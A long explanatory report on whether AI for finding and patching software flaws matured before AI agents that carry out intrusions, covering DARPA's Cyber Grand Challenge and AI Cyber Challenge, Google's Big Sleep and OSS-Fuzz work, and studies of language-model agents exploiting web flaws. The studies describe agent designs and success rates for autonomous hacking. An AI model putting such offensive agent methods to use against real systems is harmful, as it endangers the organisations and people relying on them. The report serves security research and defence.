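# AI that finds and fixes software flaws and AI that carries out intrusions: which matured first

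## What is being compared, and what "matured" means

Computer security is the work of keeping people from using computer systems in ways the owners do not allow. Much of it involves software flaws, which defenders look for in order to repair them and attackers look for in order to break in. Attackers also look for stolen passwords and careless users. Both sides have used software tools for decades, but AI that does large parts of either job by itself is newer. It includes systems that find a flaw and write the repair, and language-model agents, in which a model of the kind behind chatbots chooses an action, carries it out and uses the result to choose the next. The record of automatic repair goes back to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US military, held a contest for programs that find and fix flaws without human help. Language-model agents that break into systems appear in the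 record only from around 2023.

Those two dates do not settle which came first. Finding a flaw, writing the fix and installing it on the affected machines are separate jobs, done by different people at different speeds. A break-in also takes much more than finding a way in.

### One flaw from beginning to end

In an invented example, a programmer in March 2019 extends a server program that hospitals use to pass scanned images between departments. The new code reads an image's size from the file without checking that it is correct. A file with a false size can make the server overwrite its own memory, and a carefully prepared one can give an attacker control of the server. The program has a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner does not allow. A careful code review might have caught it, but nobody knows about it yet, so neither attackers nor defenders can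 act on it.

In February 2026 somebody finds the flaw. They may have read the code, asked an AI model to read it, or used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. The finder then has to prove that the flaw is real, usually with an input that makes the program fail. A memory error is easy to prove because the crash confirms it. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, gives this as the reason why AI finds memory errors more easily than any other kind. A missing permission check does not cause a crash. The program runs normally while letting the wrong person in, so the finder has to know what its makers intended to recognise the error.

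The finder then reports the flaw. *Coordinated disclosure* is the custom of telling the maker privately and allowing a fixed time, usually 90 days, before publishing. A report on 9 February gives the maker until 10 May. CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated such reports since 1988, gives the reason for the delay in its handbook, the *CERT Guide to CVD*: knowledge of a flaw can favour attackers for as long as the people who run the software have no remedy. During the delay, the maker has to confirm the report, rank it against all the others, and write and test a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

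Suppose the developers finish the patch on 1 April and the maker releases it on 14 April. Until the release, no hospital is any safer, because the patch exists only in the maker's code. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, mention a real case in which a fix existed in the source code but in no version that a user could install. The release usually comes with an advisory and a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, which make the flaw public. *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) found that in about 78% of the histories it covers, the maker's fix came before the flaw was public, by 17 days on average.

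The patch is released on one date, but each hospital is protected only once it installs it. One hospital does so within two days. A second waits until September because it has to test the new version with its scanners first. A third runs an old edition that the maker no longer supports. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* calls this last situation a "forever day" and also uses the term when the maker has gone out of business or the user has decided never to install the patch. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the earlier phases among finders, makers and coordinators, but in the final phase, deployment, only the organisation that runs the software acts.

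Hardly any of these dates are public. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, examined 3,758 catalogued vulnerabilities with evidence of use by attackers. They found dated evidence of a patch for 590 of them, but did not find when the maker learned of the flaw for any. Such data also do not include when the flaw entered the code or when an organisation installed the patch. Anyone who wants to show that AI gets software repaired before attackers reach it therefore lacks both of these dates, and the missing installation date is the bigger problem.

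### Where defence and attack part

A defender and an attacker do the same work until they have proved that a flaw exists. A good report includes the file that crashes the image server, and that file is also the beginning of an *exploit*, code or input that makes use of a vulnerability. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected firms early access to a model named Claude Mythos Preview. According to Mosk, when someone points the model at a program, it returns a report with a working exploit. The program's maker can use that report to write a patch, but a criminal who gets hold of it has most of what an attack requires. Whether a system that finds flaws serves defense or attack therefore depends on what someone does with its findings.

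An attacker who had found the image flaw in 2020 could have used it for six years. Until 14 April 2026 it was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet issued a patch. The word has rival meanings. CERT/CC lists several, which turn variously on whether the maker knows of the flaw, whether a fix exists and whether the public knows, and warns that two people can agree on the label without noticing that they disagree on its definition. For a comparison of repair with attack the patch is the sensible dividing line, since before it exists the hospital has nothing to install. An *n-day* is a vulnerability that is publicly known or already patched but still open wherever the patch is missing. (A flaw that becomes public before its patch is ready fits both terms.)

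Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. Bilge and Dumitraş, whose 2012 study Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude. A few attackers seem to use such flaws quietly before disclosure, and many more join them afterwards. For most hospitals, the later attacks are probably the greater danger.

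The usual measure of this race is *time to exploit*, the time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known use in an attack, which is negative when the attack comes first. It is hard to measure. Charrier and Weiner, at the security firm Mandiant, put the average at five days for flaws disclosed in 2023. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, the median is 298 days where exploitation follows disclosure, but most of their exploitation dates are the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun long before. They also first counted 458 vulnerabilities as apparently exploited before disclosure, a number that fell to 86 after they corrected for a data feed that had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack. The date an exploit first exists should therefore be recorded separately from the date it is first used against a victim, including when AI writes the exploit.

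An *intrusion* is a break-in to a computer system, from the first scouting to the final theft or damage, and an exploit is at most one part of it. The intruder begins by learning which machines respond to outside connections, what software they run and who works there. The intruder may then get in through the image server or, more simply, with a stolen password or a deceptive message. The first machine is rarely the one that matters, so the intruder uses it to gather more passwords and permissions, then spreads to other machines while trying to stay unnoticed. The last step is to carry out the goal, such as copying the patient files or locking them for ransom. None of this requires a new vulnerability, so an AI agent could become good at intrusions using only n-days and other people's passwords. An agent that is excellent at finding flaws might still fail to navigate an unfamiliar network.

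### How much the machine does alone

AI can play a small or large part in an intrusion. At the low end, a person carries out the break-in and uses AI as an aid, asking it for a piece of code or a convincing e-mail. Further up, the AI system carries out whole steps while a person directs it and approves the important ones, for instance by choosing the victim and authorizing the theft. At the high end, a person gives the system a goal, and it chooses and executes the steps without further human involvement until it succeeds or stops. An *autonomous offensive agent* is a language-model system that carries out intrusions with little or no human direction. The levels can be hard to tell apart, since a person who approves every proposal without reading it is barely directing the system.

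The same scale applies to defence. At the low end is a programmer who asks a chatbot to explain a crash, and at the high end is a *cyber reasoning system*, a program that finds vulnerabilities, proves them and patches them without human help. Defenders have good reasons to keep people involved. A bad patch can stop the hospital's server as thoroughly as an attack would, so the software's maker wants a person to review it and the hospital wants to test it first. Criminals have less need for such checks, because if an agent fails against one victim, they can move on to another.

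Autonomy is different from maturity, though reports of striking tests tend to conflate them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had Mythos Preview attack a *cyber range*, in this case a simulated corporate network built for testing attacks. Mosk recounts that the model went from scouting to full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts. That is a high degree of autonomy, but the network was simulated and had no active defenders.

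### Four stages of maturity

A technology can be called mature when it works in a test, when it has worked once in real use, when people use it every day, or when its use has had a measurable effect. Technologies often meet these four standards years apart, so the comparison is fair only if both kinds of AI have to meet the same one.

| Stage | Finding and repairing flaws | Carrying out intrusions |
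|---|---|---|
| Works in a test | The system finds and patches flaws in a contest or benchmark | The agent completes an attack on a cyber range |
| Has worked on real software or a real target | A maker confirms a previously unknown flaw, or accepts the patch | An investigator or victim confirms a break-in that the agent carried out |
| Is in routine use | Makers and users run the system as part of ordinary work | Attackers use such agents regularly, and defenders keep meeting them |
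| Has a measurable effect on security at large | Attackers find fewer usable flaws across many organisations | Break-ins become more frequent, faster or costlier across many organisations |

Each row on the defensive side also has separate entries for finding flaws, writing patches and installing them. They are separate because a system can be in routine use for finding flaws while patching is still being tested and installation has not changed.

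The choice of row can reverse the answer. Suppose a repair system wins a contest in August, and an intrusion agent first takes over a test network the following April. Defence then leads by eight months at the first stage. Suppose also that makers and hospitals need two years from the contest before they routinely accept machine-written patches, while criminals, who don't need anyone's approval, start using the agent daily three months after its test. Attack then leads by more than a year at the third stage.

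The evidence is also uneven. Companies announce the flaws their systems find, sometimes before outsiders can check the claim, while attackers disclose very little. After a break-in, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent issued the commands. The first AI intrusion may therefore have happened earlier than the first confirmed one.

The last stage is the hardest to establish. Mosk tries to do so by comparing firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese firms that could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their published vulnerabilities, and the share of those that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds. But the number that attackers used did not change, and the share can fall just because firms publish more flaws that no attacker would have used. Mosk also notes that a maker's fix does not show whether or when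 anyone installed it. Even a favourable result therefore covers only finding and patching, not whether the fix reached the hospital's server.

### Why the order matters

The order in which the two matured bears on a wider argument about advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the common picture of such AI as a single powerful agent with aims of its own. He argued that it could instead come as many *bounded AI services*, each of which does one defined task for a client within set inputs, outputs, resources and time, then stops. Translation is his standard example, and a system that takes in faulty code and returns a patch would be another. Drexler expected high-level services to come before general agents, or at least thought that they readily could. People might then use the interval to prepare, by having AI systems play attacker and defender against each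 other in exercises and by putting well-equipped security services in place before dangerous agents appeared. But he regarded AI services as neutral in their potential uses, and his examples include computer hacking right beside computer security.

Cybersecurity is one of the few fields where dates can show whether AI services arrive before AI agents, because it contains both a fairly bounded task, repair, and a task that calls for an agent, intrusion. The dates cannot settle a thesis about AI far beyond human ability, but they can show whether the service came first in this field and whether that gave defenders a *head start*, meaning time to repair systems with an AI capability before attackers can turn an equal one against them. Drexler's original report pictured specialised systems behind specialised services. His review four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, observes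 that a single general language model can provide many distinct services, and that general agents may be easier to reach than he had thought. If the model that writes the patch can also run the intrusion, the service and the agent may arrive at the same time. Any head start would then have to come from who is allowed to use the model first and how quickly defenders install patches.

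## 2016 to 2024: from automated fuzzing to the first language-model results

DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. More than 100 teams had registered (Brumley, 2018, *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*), and seven reached the final, each with a cyber reasoning system that had to work without human help. The final ran for 96 rounds over a little more than nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The organisers sent all seven systems the same programs, written for the contest with planted flaws. They supplied only compiled versions, so the systems had to work from machine code rather than source code. A system earned points by attacking its rivals' copies of a program and by keeping its own copy safe and working.

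An attack counted only if it proved something worse than an ordinary crash. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of the scoring, describes two accepted proofs. The attacking system could crash the program with agreed values in the processor, which represented taking over the machine, or make it leak four bytes from a secret area of memory, which represented stealing data. According to Computerworld, the competing programs applied preset policies for analysing code and responding to what they found. They did not use language models.

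### How Mayhem found flaws

The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues had presented the original system in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* as a way to find exploitable flaws in compiled programs, with a working exploit for every flaw it reported. So the system that won a contest in automated defence began as a tool for writing exploits. Brumley, who co-founded the company, describes an earlier run over 37,391 programs from Debian, a free operating system. The run used three years of processor time and found 13,875 new bugs. For 250 of them, Mayhem wrote an exploit that opened a command line on the machine, at a cost of about $21 per exploit.

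Mayhem combined two methods with different weaknesses. One, fuzzing, is fast but gets stuck at conditions that generated inputs rarely satisfy. Suppose the hospital image server from the earlier example processes a file only if it begins with a particular four-byte code. There are about 4.3 billion possible four-byte values, so a fuzzer that guesses at random will almost never reach the flaw in the code behind that check.

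*Symbolic execution* handles such checks by treating the input as a set of unknowns, as in algebra. It follows the program's instructions and records the condition the input must meet for the program to take each branch. For the image server, the path to the flaw might need the first four bytes to equal the code $c$ and the width and height to satisfy $w \times h > N$, where $N$ is the memory set aside for the image. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying such conditions, then produces a file that meets both and triggers the flaw. But a program with $n$ independent branches can have up to $2^n$ paths, and the system can't follow them all. Colyer (2018), in *QSYM*, writes that the solver-based method copes with complex conditions but runs much more slowly than a fuzzer.

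In Mayhem, the symbolic executor found inputs that got past difficult checks and handed them to the fuzzer, which then quickly explored the code behind those checks. By Brumley's count, fuzzing produced 67% of the bugs that Mayhem found in the contest and symbolic execution 33%. He warns that the split reflects only which method made the final discovery, since many of the fuzzer's finds depended on inputs from the symbolic executor.

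### What a patch was worth

Mayhem wrote two kinds of patch. One added general safety checks throughout a program, whether or not Mayhem had found a flaw in it. The other added a check at the location of a specific bug. Before using either, Mayhem generated test inputs from the original program and replayed them on the patched version to check its output and measure how much slower it ran. It then decided whether to install the patch, since a slow patch could lose it more points than an attack would.

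That decision followed from the scoring. For each program in each round, the organisers multiplied three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \text{availability} \times \text{security} \times \text{evaluation}$$

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell when the program failed functional tests or used more than about 5% extra time or memory. Security was 2 if no rival proved a flaw in the program that round, and 1 otherwise. Evaluation began at 1 and rose towards 2 with the share of rivals the system successfully attacked. A perfect round was worth 4. A system that left a program alone earned 2 if no rival attacked it successfully and 1 if one did.

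When a system installed a patch, the organisers also took the program out of service for one round, which reduced its availability, and so its whole score, to zero. They meant this to represent downtime, which real businesses rarely tolerate. A system under successful attack could expect 1 point a round if it did nothing. If it patched, it got 0 for one round and then 2 a round, so it was ahead from the third round on. Patching a program that no rival could attack lost 2 points with no later gain. Rivals proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 sets of programs in the final, so waiting for an attack before patching would have scored better than patching everything, as Price and colleagues point out. At least two teams also badly slowed their own services with faulty patches.

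In *the only winning move*, the pseudonymous security researcher fuzyll (2016) calculated from the published score data that a system that did nothing would have finished third, with 258,500 points. Mayhem won with 270,042 out of a possible 568,800, although it stood idle for about the last 30 rounds because data reached it too slowly. In fuzyll's table, Mayhem never outscores the do-nothing system in any round after the 38th, so its whole margin over that system came from earlier rounds. The do-nothing total may be too high, since the data would not show an attack that failed only because every rival had already patched. According to slides from the ISSISP summer school (2017), Mayhem ranked first of seven on availability and sixth on both defence and attack.

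The systems had shown in the qualifying round that they could patch programs. The organisers ran their own attacks against every patched program in that round, and a patch that stopped none of them scored zero. They left those attacks out of the final, and Price and colleagues think this hid some of the systems' patching ability. The final does show that an automatic patch can be correct and still not be worth installing, which is also the hospital's problem.

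### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of DEF CON Capture the Flag, a contest for the best human hacking teams, invited Mayhem to compete the next day. DARPA (2016) quoted its programme manager, Mike Walker, as saying that any finish for the machine "save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, close behind the team in fourteenth place (73,368) and far behind the winners (113,555). According to the organisers, LegitBS (2016), Mayhem had moved ahead of human teams many times during the game.

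In ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, members of the team recall that DARPA's contest had about 100 mostly easy or medium programs over eight hours, while DEF CON had perhaps a dozen much harder ones. They also blame technical problems for Mayhem's performance at DEF CON. Brumley, who mentored the winning human team too, says his students suspected a line of code but could not exploit it, because the conditions for reaching the flaw were too complicated to keep in their heads. Mayhem produced an exploit in a fraction of a second. But it could look only for kinds of flaw that its builders had programmed in, whereas people invent new kinds.

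After the contest, customers bought Mayhem mainly to find bugs. SoS-VO's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs for the Pentagon* lists the US Army, Navy and Air Force and the internet company Cloudflare among its users, and mentions a $45 million Pentagon contract to extend the work. Brumley said in the article that the product helped human experts rather than replacing them. The 2016 technology for finding flaws went into regular service, but the technology for patching programs and redeploying them unsupervised was used much less, as far as the public record shows.

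### 2023: language models as assistants

Fuzzing still required much manual work. A fuzzer cannot run a software library directly, so a programmer first writes a *fuzz target*, a short program that feeds generated data into one of the library's functions. Code without a target goes untested. In August 2023 Google began using a language model to write these targets for OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source software. At this point the model did the first two of the job's five steps: drafting the target and fixing the errors that stopped it compiling. The remaining steps were to run the target briefly and correct obvious mistakes, run it for longer and work out what caused each crash, and repair the flaw.

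PentestGPT, which Deng and colleagues also published in August 2023, applied language models to penetration testing, in which testers break into a client's systems by agreement to find weak points. Their test set was 13 practice machines from public training sites, divided into 182 smaller tasks. They found that plain chatbots lost track of the overall attack as the conversation grew longer. PentestGPT therefore used separate model sessions to keep the plan, turn the next task into commands and condense the tools' long output. It completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, did alone. But a person had to type in the commands and feed back the results, which puts PentestGPT at the low end of the scale of autonomy. The practice machines were also designed to have a way in, and nobody was defending them.

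### February to June 2024: agents that exploit flaws

In February 2024, a group at the University of Illinois that included Richard Fang and Daniel Kang published a paper on agents that no longer needed a human operator to attack websites. The group built 15 websites, each with a planted flaw, and told an agent running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to hack them. They didn't tell it what the flaws were, but it could use a browser and read background documents on web attacks. The agent hacked 11 of the 15 sites within five ten-minute attempts. The group then tried it on about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal data.

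Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites*, thought that this last result deserved more attention than the headline figure. His main complaint was that the paper did not compare the agent with free tools that use no AI, which had long found and exploited the same kinds of flaw by trial and error. The paper also did not release its prompts or describe the websites in detail, so outsiders could not tell how hard the tasks were. *Agentic AI Security*, a later survey, reports that performance fell dramatically when agents did not have the help of documents or detailed prompts.

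In April the group turned to flaws in real software. For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 publicly known vulnerabilities (n-days in this report) in web applications, Python packages and a tool for running software in isolated containers. They set up private copies of the software so that no real users were at risk. The agent was a model with only 91 lines of code around it, and it had a browser, a command line, a code interpreter, web search and the CVE description of each flaw.

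| GPT-4's result on 15 public flaws | Share |
|---|---|
| Exploited at least once in five attempts, with the description | 87% |
| Success per attempt, with the description | 40% |
| Exploited at least once in five attempts, without the description | 7% |
| Correctly identified in five attempts, without the description | 33% |

Nine other models scored zero even with the description. GPT-4's drop from 87% to 7% without the description is the most informative result in the paper because it separates the ability to exploit a flaw from the ability to find one. GPT-4 could usually turn a description into a working attack, but without one it identified five of the flaws and exploited one of those. Fang and colleagues conclude that the agent was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at finding them.

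They also estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. The saving is modest and rests on guesses about the expert's time and pay, but an attacker can more easily run many copies of an agent at once than hire many experts.

Rohlf objected again in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), describing the set as small and made up mostly of familiar kinds of web flaw. Some caution is justified because the agent could search the web, so in some cases it may have found published attack code instead of working out the exploit. Also, the two conventional scanners in the comparison scored zero, but Fang and colleagues could not run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages. Still, criminals can use public descriptions of n-days against operators who have been slow to install patches,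 so the easier version of the test is also realistic. Later models needed less help. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had built eight working exploits by itself across 18 recent Firefox patches.

The group next tried to close the gap between 87% and 7%. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), first published in June, attributed part of the gap to planning. A single agent that had started on one line of attack found it hard to go back and try another, and its working memory filled up with web pages. To address this, the group had a planning agent explore the website and choose where to look, a manager agent pick a specialist, and the specialist attempt one kind of attack. In the revised paper, the group tested this team of agents on 14 web flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. The agents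 exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts, and 18% of individual attempts succeeded. The five-attempt rate was twice that of a single GPT-4 agent without a description of the flaw, but an agent that had the description still did considerably better.

The 14 flaws described as "zero-day" in the title all had public CVE entries, which the researchers kept from the agents, so they were n-days to everyone else. Schneier (2024), in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, noted that the models were not finding new vulnerabilities, and suggested thinking about what would happen if someone combined them with another AI that did. Each specialist agent was given five or six documents on its type of attack, and the prompts supplied what the attack needed, such as a user account. In one recorded case, the agent found the flaw in the administrator's pages after logging in with a password from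 the researchers, which a real intruder would first have had to get. In one run of the same case, the agent exploited a different flaw of the same kind from the one in the catalogue, so the agents were not merely repeating known answers.

Meanwhile, work on finding flaws had moved beyond fuzz targets. In June 2024, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, described Project Naptime, which gave a language model tools that a human researcher would use, including a code browser and a debugger. It beat the best published results on CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. The test programs were small and their flaws already known, so the results did not show that Naptime could find unknown flaws in real software.

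### August 2024: a contest for repair and a benchmark for attack

In 2024, DARPA held the semifinal of a new contest, the AI Cyber Challenge. The final followed in August 2025. This time the systems had the source code, and they worked on five widely used open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database SQLite, the automation server Jenkins and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. The systems no longer attacked rivals, so the contest came closer to testing repair as a bounded service than the one Mayhem won in 2016.

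Teams submitted nearly 40 systems to DARPA's competition (DARPA, 2024). Together, the systems found 22 different planted flaws across all five software projects and patched 15 of them, across four projects. These are combined totals, so they are weak evidence of what any single system could do. Team Atlanta's system also found a bug in SQLite that nobody had planted, and the organisers reported it to the developers. The seven teams that advanced had a year to improve their systems.

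A better test of attack skills appeared the same month. Cybench, by Andy Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University, is a set of 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. In each task, the agent gets some files or access to a server and has to use a command line to find a hidden piece of text. Human teams had already competed on these tasks, so the researchers could measure each task's difficulty by the fastest team's time, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks, and no model solved one that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. The researchers also ran a version that broke tasks into smaller questions, which helps show where an agent gets stuck but also gives it part of the plan.

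Cybench addresses some of Rohlf's complaints, since its tasks are public and come with a human comparison. But the tasks are still puzzles that the agent knows have solutions, and a wrong guess alerts nobody. They also do not require the agent to move between machines on a network, which takes up much of a real intrusion.

### October and November 2024: Big Sleep and the fuzzing results

Naptime had by then become Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Team Atlanta's find led the Big Sleep team to test SQLite too, hoping to find a more serious flaw. In early October they reported an exploitable memory flaw to SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day. Project Zero said that, as far as it knew, this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

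The method was based on the observation that attackers often exploit *variants*, which are close relatives of flaws that a software maker has already fixed. A programmer may correct a mistake in one place and miss the same mistake in another. Looking for variants is also easier for a language model than searching a large program for any flaw, because the search starts from a specific kind of flaw.

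The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and discarded the trivial ones. They gave the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the programmer's note and the altered lines for each remaining change. They then asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current code. In the successful run, the agent read the change, picked out functions that might contain a similar error and examined them. It then wrote a test based on one that came with the change, but the test failed because it needed an add-on missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent searched the code for a built-in feature to replace the add-on and rewrote the test to use it, and the new test crashed SQLite.

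The crash came from a slightly different mistake than the one the agent had been pursuing. SQLite identifies a table's columns by number but uses −1 as a special value for the row identifier. One function did not allow for the −1 and, in an ordinary build, would have written to memory outside its proper area. The agent had been vague about what it was looking for, but after the crash it explained the cause correctly and wrote a summary that the team considered almost ready to send. The flaw was only loosely related to the change that started the search, which the team says is also common when people hunt for variants.

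SQLite's developers and OSS-Fuzz had fuzzed the program for years, so the team looked into why nobody had found the flaw that way. Configuration was one reason. OSS-Fuzz tested a build without the feature concerned, another fuzz target contained an older version of the function that did not have the flaw, and hardly anyone seemed to use the one setup that would have covered it. The team then checked that a fuzzer's starting examples contained the necessary keywords and ran it on the right build for 150 hours of processor time, but it still found nothing. Fuzzers usually keep an input if it reaches new code, but the faulty code ran normally for almost every input, so reaching it did not show that the fuzzer was close to triggering the flaw. Most random changes to a database query also make it invalid, and SQLite rejects invalid queries before they reach the faulty code.

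The team called the result highly experimental and thought a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably do at least as well. The timing of the find matters as much as the method, because the flaw had not yet appeared in an official release. Users had no patch to install, and attackers had no chance to exploit the flaw in a release before it was fixed. This fully solves the problem of getting users to install patches, but only for flaws caught in new code.

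At about the same time, the fuzz targets that Google's models had been writing since 2023 found vulnerabilities in old code. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024), published on 20 November, reported 26 new vulnerabilities, all in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already tested for hundreds of thousands of hours. The model now handled the first four of the five steps. It could read a crash report and judge whether the fault lay in the project or in its own fuzz target, which otherwise takes up a programmer's time. The new targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects.

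One of the 26 was CVE-2024-9143, in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. Google reported it on 16 September and a fix appeared on 16 October. The flaw had probably been in the code for two decades, and Google thought the existing human-written targets could not have found it. The 26 were few compared with the more than 11,000 vulnerabilities OSS-Fuzz had helped to fix in eight years, but they came from code where the older method had stopped finding much. Google had planned but not yet achieved the fifth step, writing the patch, and its automatic sorting of crashes was not yet reliable enough to use without human review.

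### Where each side stood at the end of 2024

| Stage | Finding flaws | Writing patches | Carrying out intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in a test | Yes, in 2016 without language models and in 2024 with them | Yes, in both DARPA contests | In part: agents exploited single flaws on test copies |
| Has worked on real software or a real target | Yes, in SQLite and OpenSSL | Not shown by these projects | No confirmed break-in by an agent |
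| Is in routine use | Yes for ordinary fuzzing, just beginning for language models | No sign of it in these projects | No sign of it |
| Has a measurable effect on security at large | Not shown for language models | Not shown | Not shown |

Finding flaws was clearly ahead of fixing them. Google was already running AI-written fuzz targets on a large scale, though it had yet to make them a standard part of OSS-Fuzz. Automated patching had passed its first test eight years earlier, but the work described here shows no visible progress since then. The maintainers of SQLite and OpenSSL published the fixes for those projects.

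None of the 2024 intrusion experiments took an agent through a whole attack, from scouting a network to reaching its goal, so even the first stage was incomplete. The entries below the first stage are less certain because criminals do not publish their results. Public reports of break-ins run largely by AI begin in 2025.

Defence therefore led at the end of 2024, but its lead was in finding flaws, the skill attackers can most easily use themselves. The table omits patch installation because hardly anyone had tried to automate it. Only the systems in the 2016 final had installed their own patches, on machines where nothing depended on the result. When OpenSSL released its fix in October 2024, the people running the affected servers still had to install it themselves.

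## August 2025: DARPA's contest for systems that find and patch flaws

The seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge each had $2 million to improve their systems after the semifinal. The scored round began on 26 June 2025. As in the semifinal, the systems worked on real open-source programs with planted flaws. DARPA announced the results on 8 August. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two South Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second with Buttercup.

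### What the systems received and how they scored

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. The group includes members of Team Atlanta, two other finalist teams and Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. They could use the organisers' database, but several of them also had a stake in how the contest is seen.

The organisers sent every system the same 48 scored tasks over about 143 hours. The tasks came from 24 open-source projects, including the download tool curl, the network analyser Wireshark and PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. Each task came with the source code, the scripts that build the program, and one or more fuzz targets. In 16 tasks, the flaws could be anywhere in the program, and the system had 12 hours. In the other 32, the system also received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change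 had introduced. The organisers planted 63 flaws. They wrote most by hand, modelling them on old flaws, so that a language model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on patching agents, teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them, so one unhandled failure could end a team's contest. The systems had no general internet access, but they could call commercial language models. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for those models. Within these limits, each system came close to Drexler's bounded service.

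| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that proves a flaw by making the program fail | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on a report from a code-scanning tool, which might be false | 0.5 to 1 |
| A grouping of the items that concern the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The organisers set these values by how much of a developer's time a submission would save or waste. A patch therefore earned three times as much as a proof, and a system lost points for a wrong grouping. A system that submitted a proof and a patch immediately got 8 points, but only 4 if it waited until the deadline.

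The organisers then reduced a system's points on each task according to $a$, the share of its submissions that were correct. Team Atlanta gives the factor as:

$$1-(1-a)^4$$

A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing to the accuracy penalty. At 50% it lost about 6% of its score, and at 40% about 13%. A program's maintainer would mind much more than a 6% penalty suggests if half the patches they received were wrong. The penalty still decided second place, because the Theori team lost 16.3 points to it and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

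The contest required less attacking ability than the one in 2016, because an ordinary crash now counted as proof of a flaw.

### From source code to a proved flaw

Atlantis combined several systems. Three looked for flaws, one in C programs, one in Java and one in both, while others wrote patches and assessed the scanning tools' reports. Team Atlanta kept the three finders independent so that a failure in one would not stop the others. Buttercup was a single pipeline that split the work into small, fixed steps and used a language model only where conventional tools fell short. Trail of Bits also avoided the most expensive models, reasoning that a cheaper one could handle a small enough step.

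| Step | Language model's part | Conventional part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | Reads code and picks suspicious places | Works out which functions call which |
| Generating inputs | Writes small programs that produce inputs | Fuzzers vary the inputs and measure what code they reach |
| Proving the flaw | Writes inputs aimed at one suspected flaw | Runs the program, detects the failure and removes duplicates |
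| Drafting the patch | Diagnoses the cause and writes the new code | Looks up the relevant parts of the program |
| Testing the patch | In some systems, judges whether it treats the cause | Rebuilds the program, repeats the crash and runs the tests |

Atlantis first compiled the program in several versions, located its fuzz targets and divided its budget among them. Its agents then read the code and picked out places that might contain a flaw, and conventional tools checked whether input could reach them. Most Java flaws involve a risky call to another component, such as one that builds a database command, so for Java programs Atlantis collected these calls and steered its search towards them. Buttercup's agent picked out suspect code while trying to write an input that would crash the program, rather than in a separate step.

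A fuzzer works much better if it starts from examples in roughly the right format. In both systems, a model read the fuzz target, worked out what kind of data it expected and wrote a short Python program to produce it. *ATLANTIS*, the winners' technical report (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), describes one component that generated 20 samples this way, measured how much of the program they reached and had the model revise its code, for four rounds. Ordinary fuzzers then varied the resulting inputs. Atlantis ran several fuzzers side by side and passed useful inputs between them, because each did well on different programs.

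In the earlier example of the hospital image server, a model could read the check for the four-byte code and write a file that begins with it, while Mayhem needed a solver to do this. Atlantis also had symbolic execution, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, attribute only 1.7% of the system's results to it. In 2016, Brumley credited the method with a third of the bugs Mayhem found.

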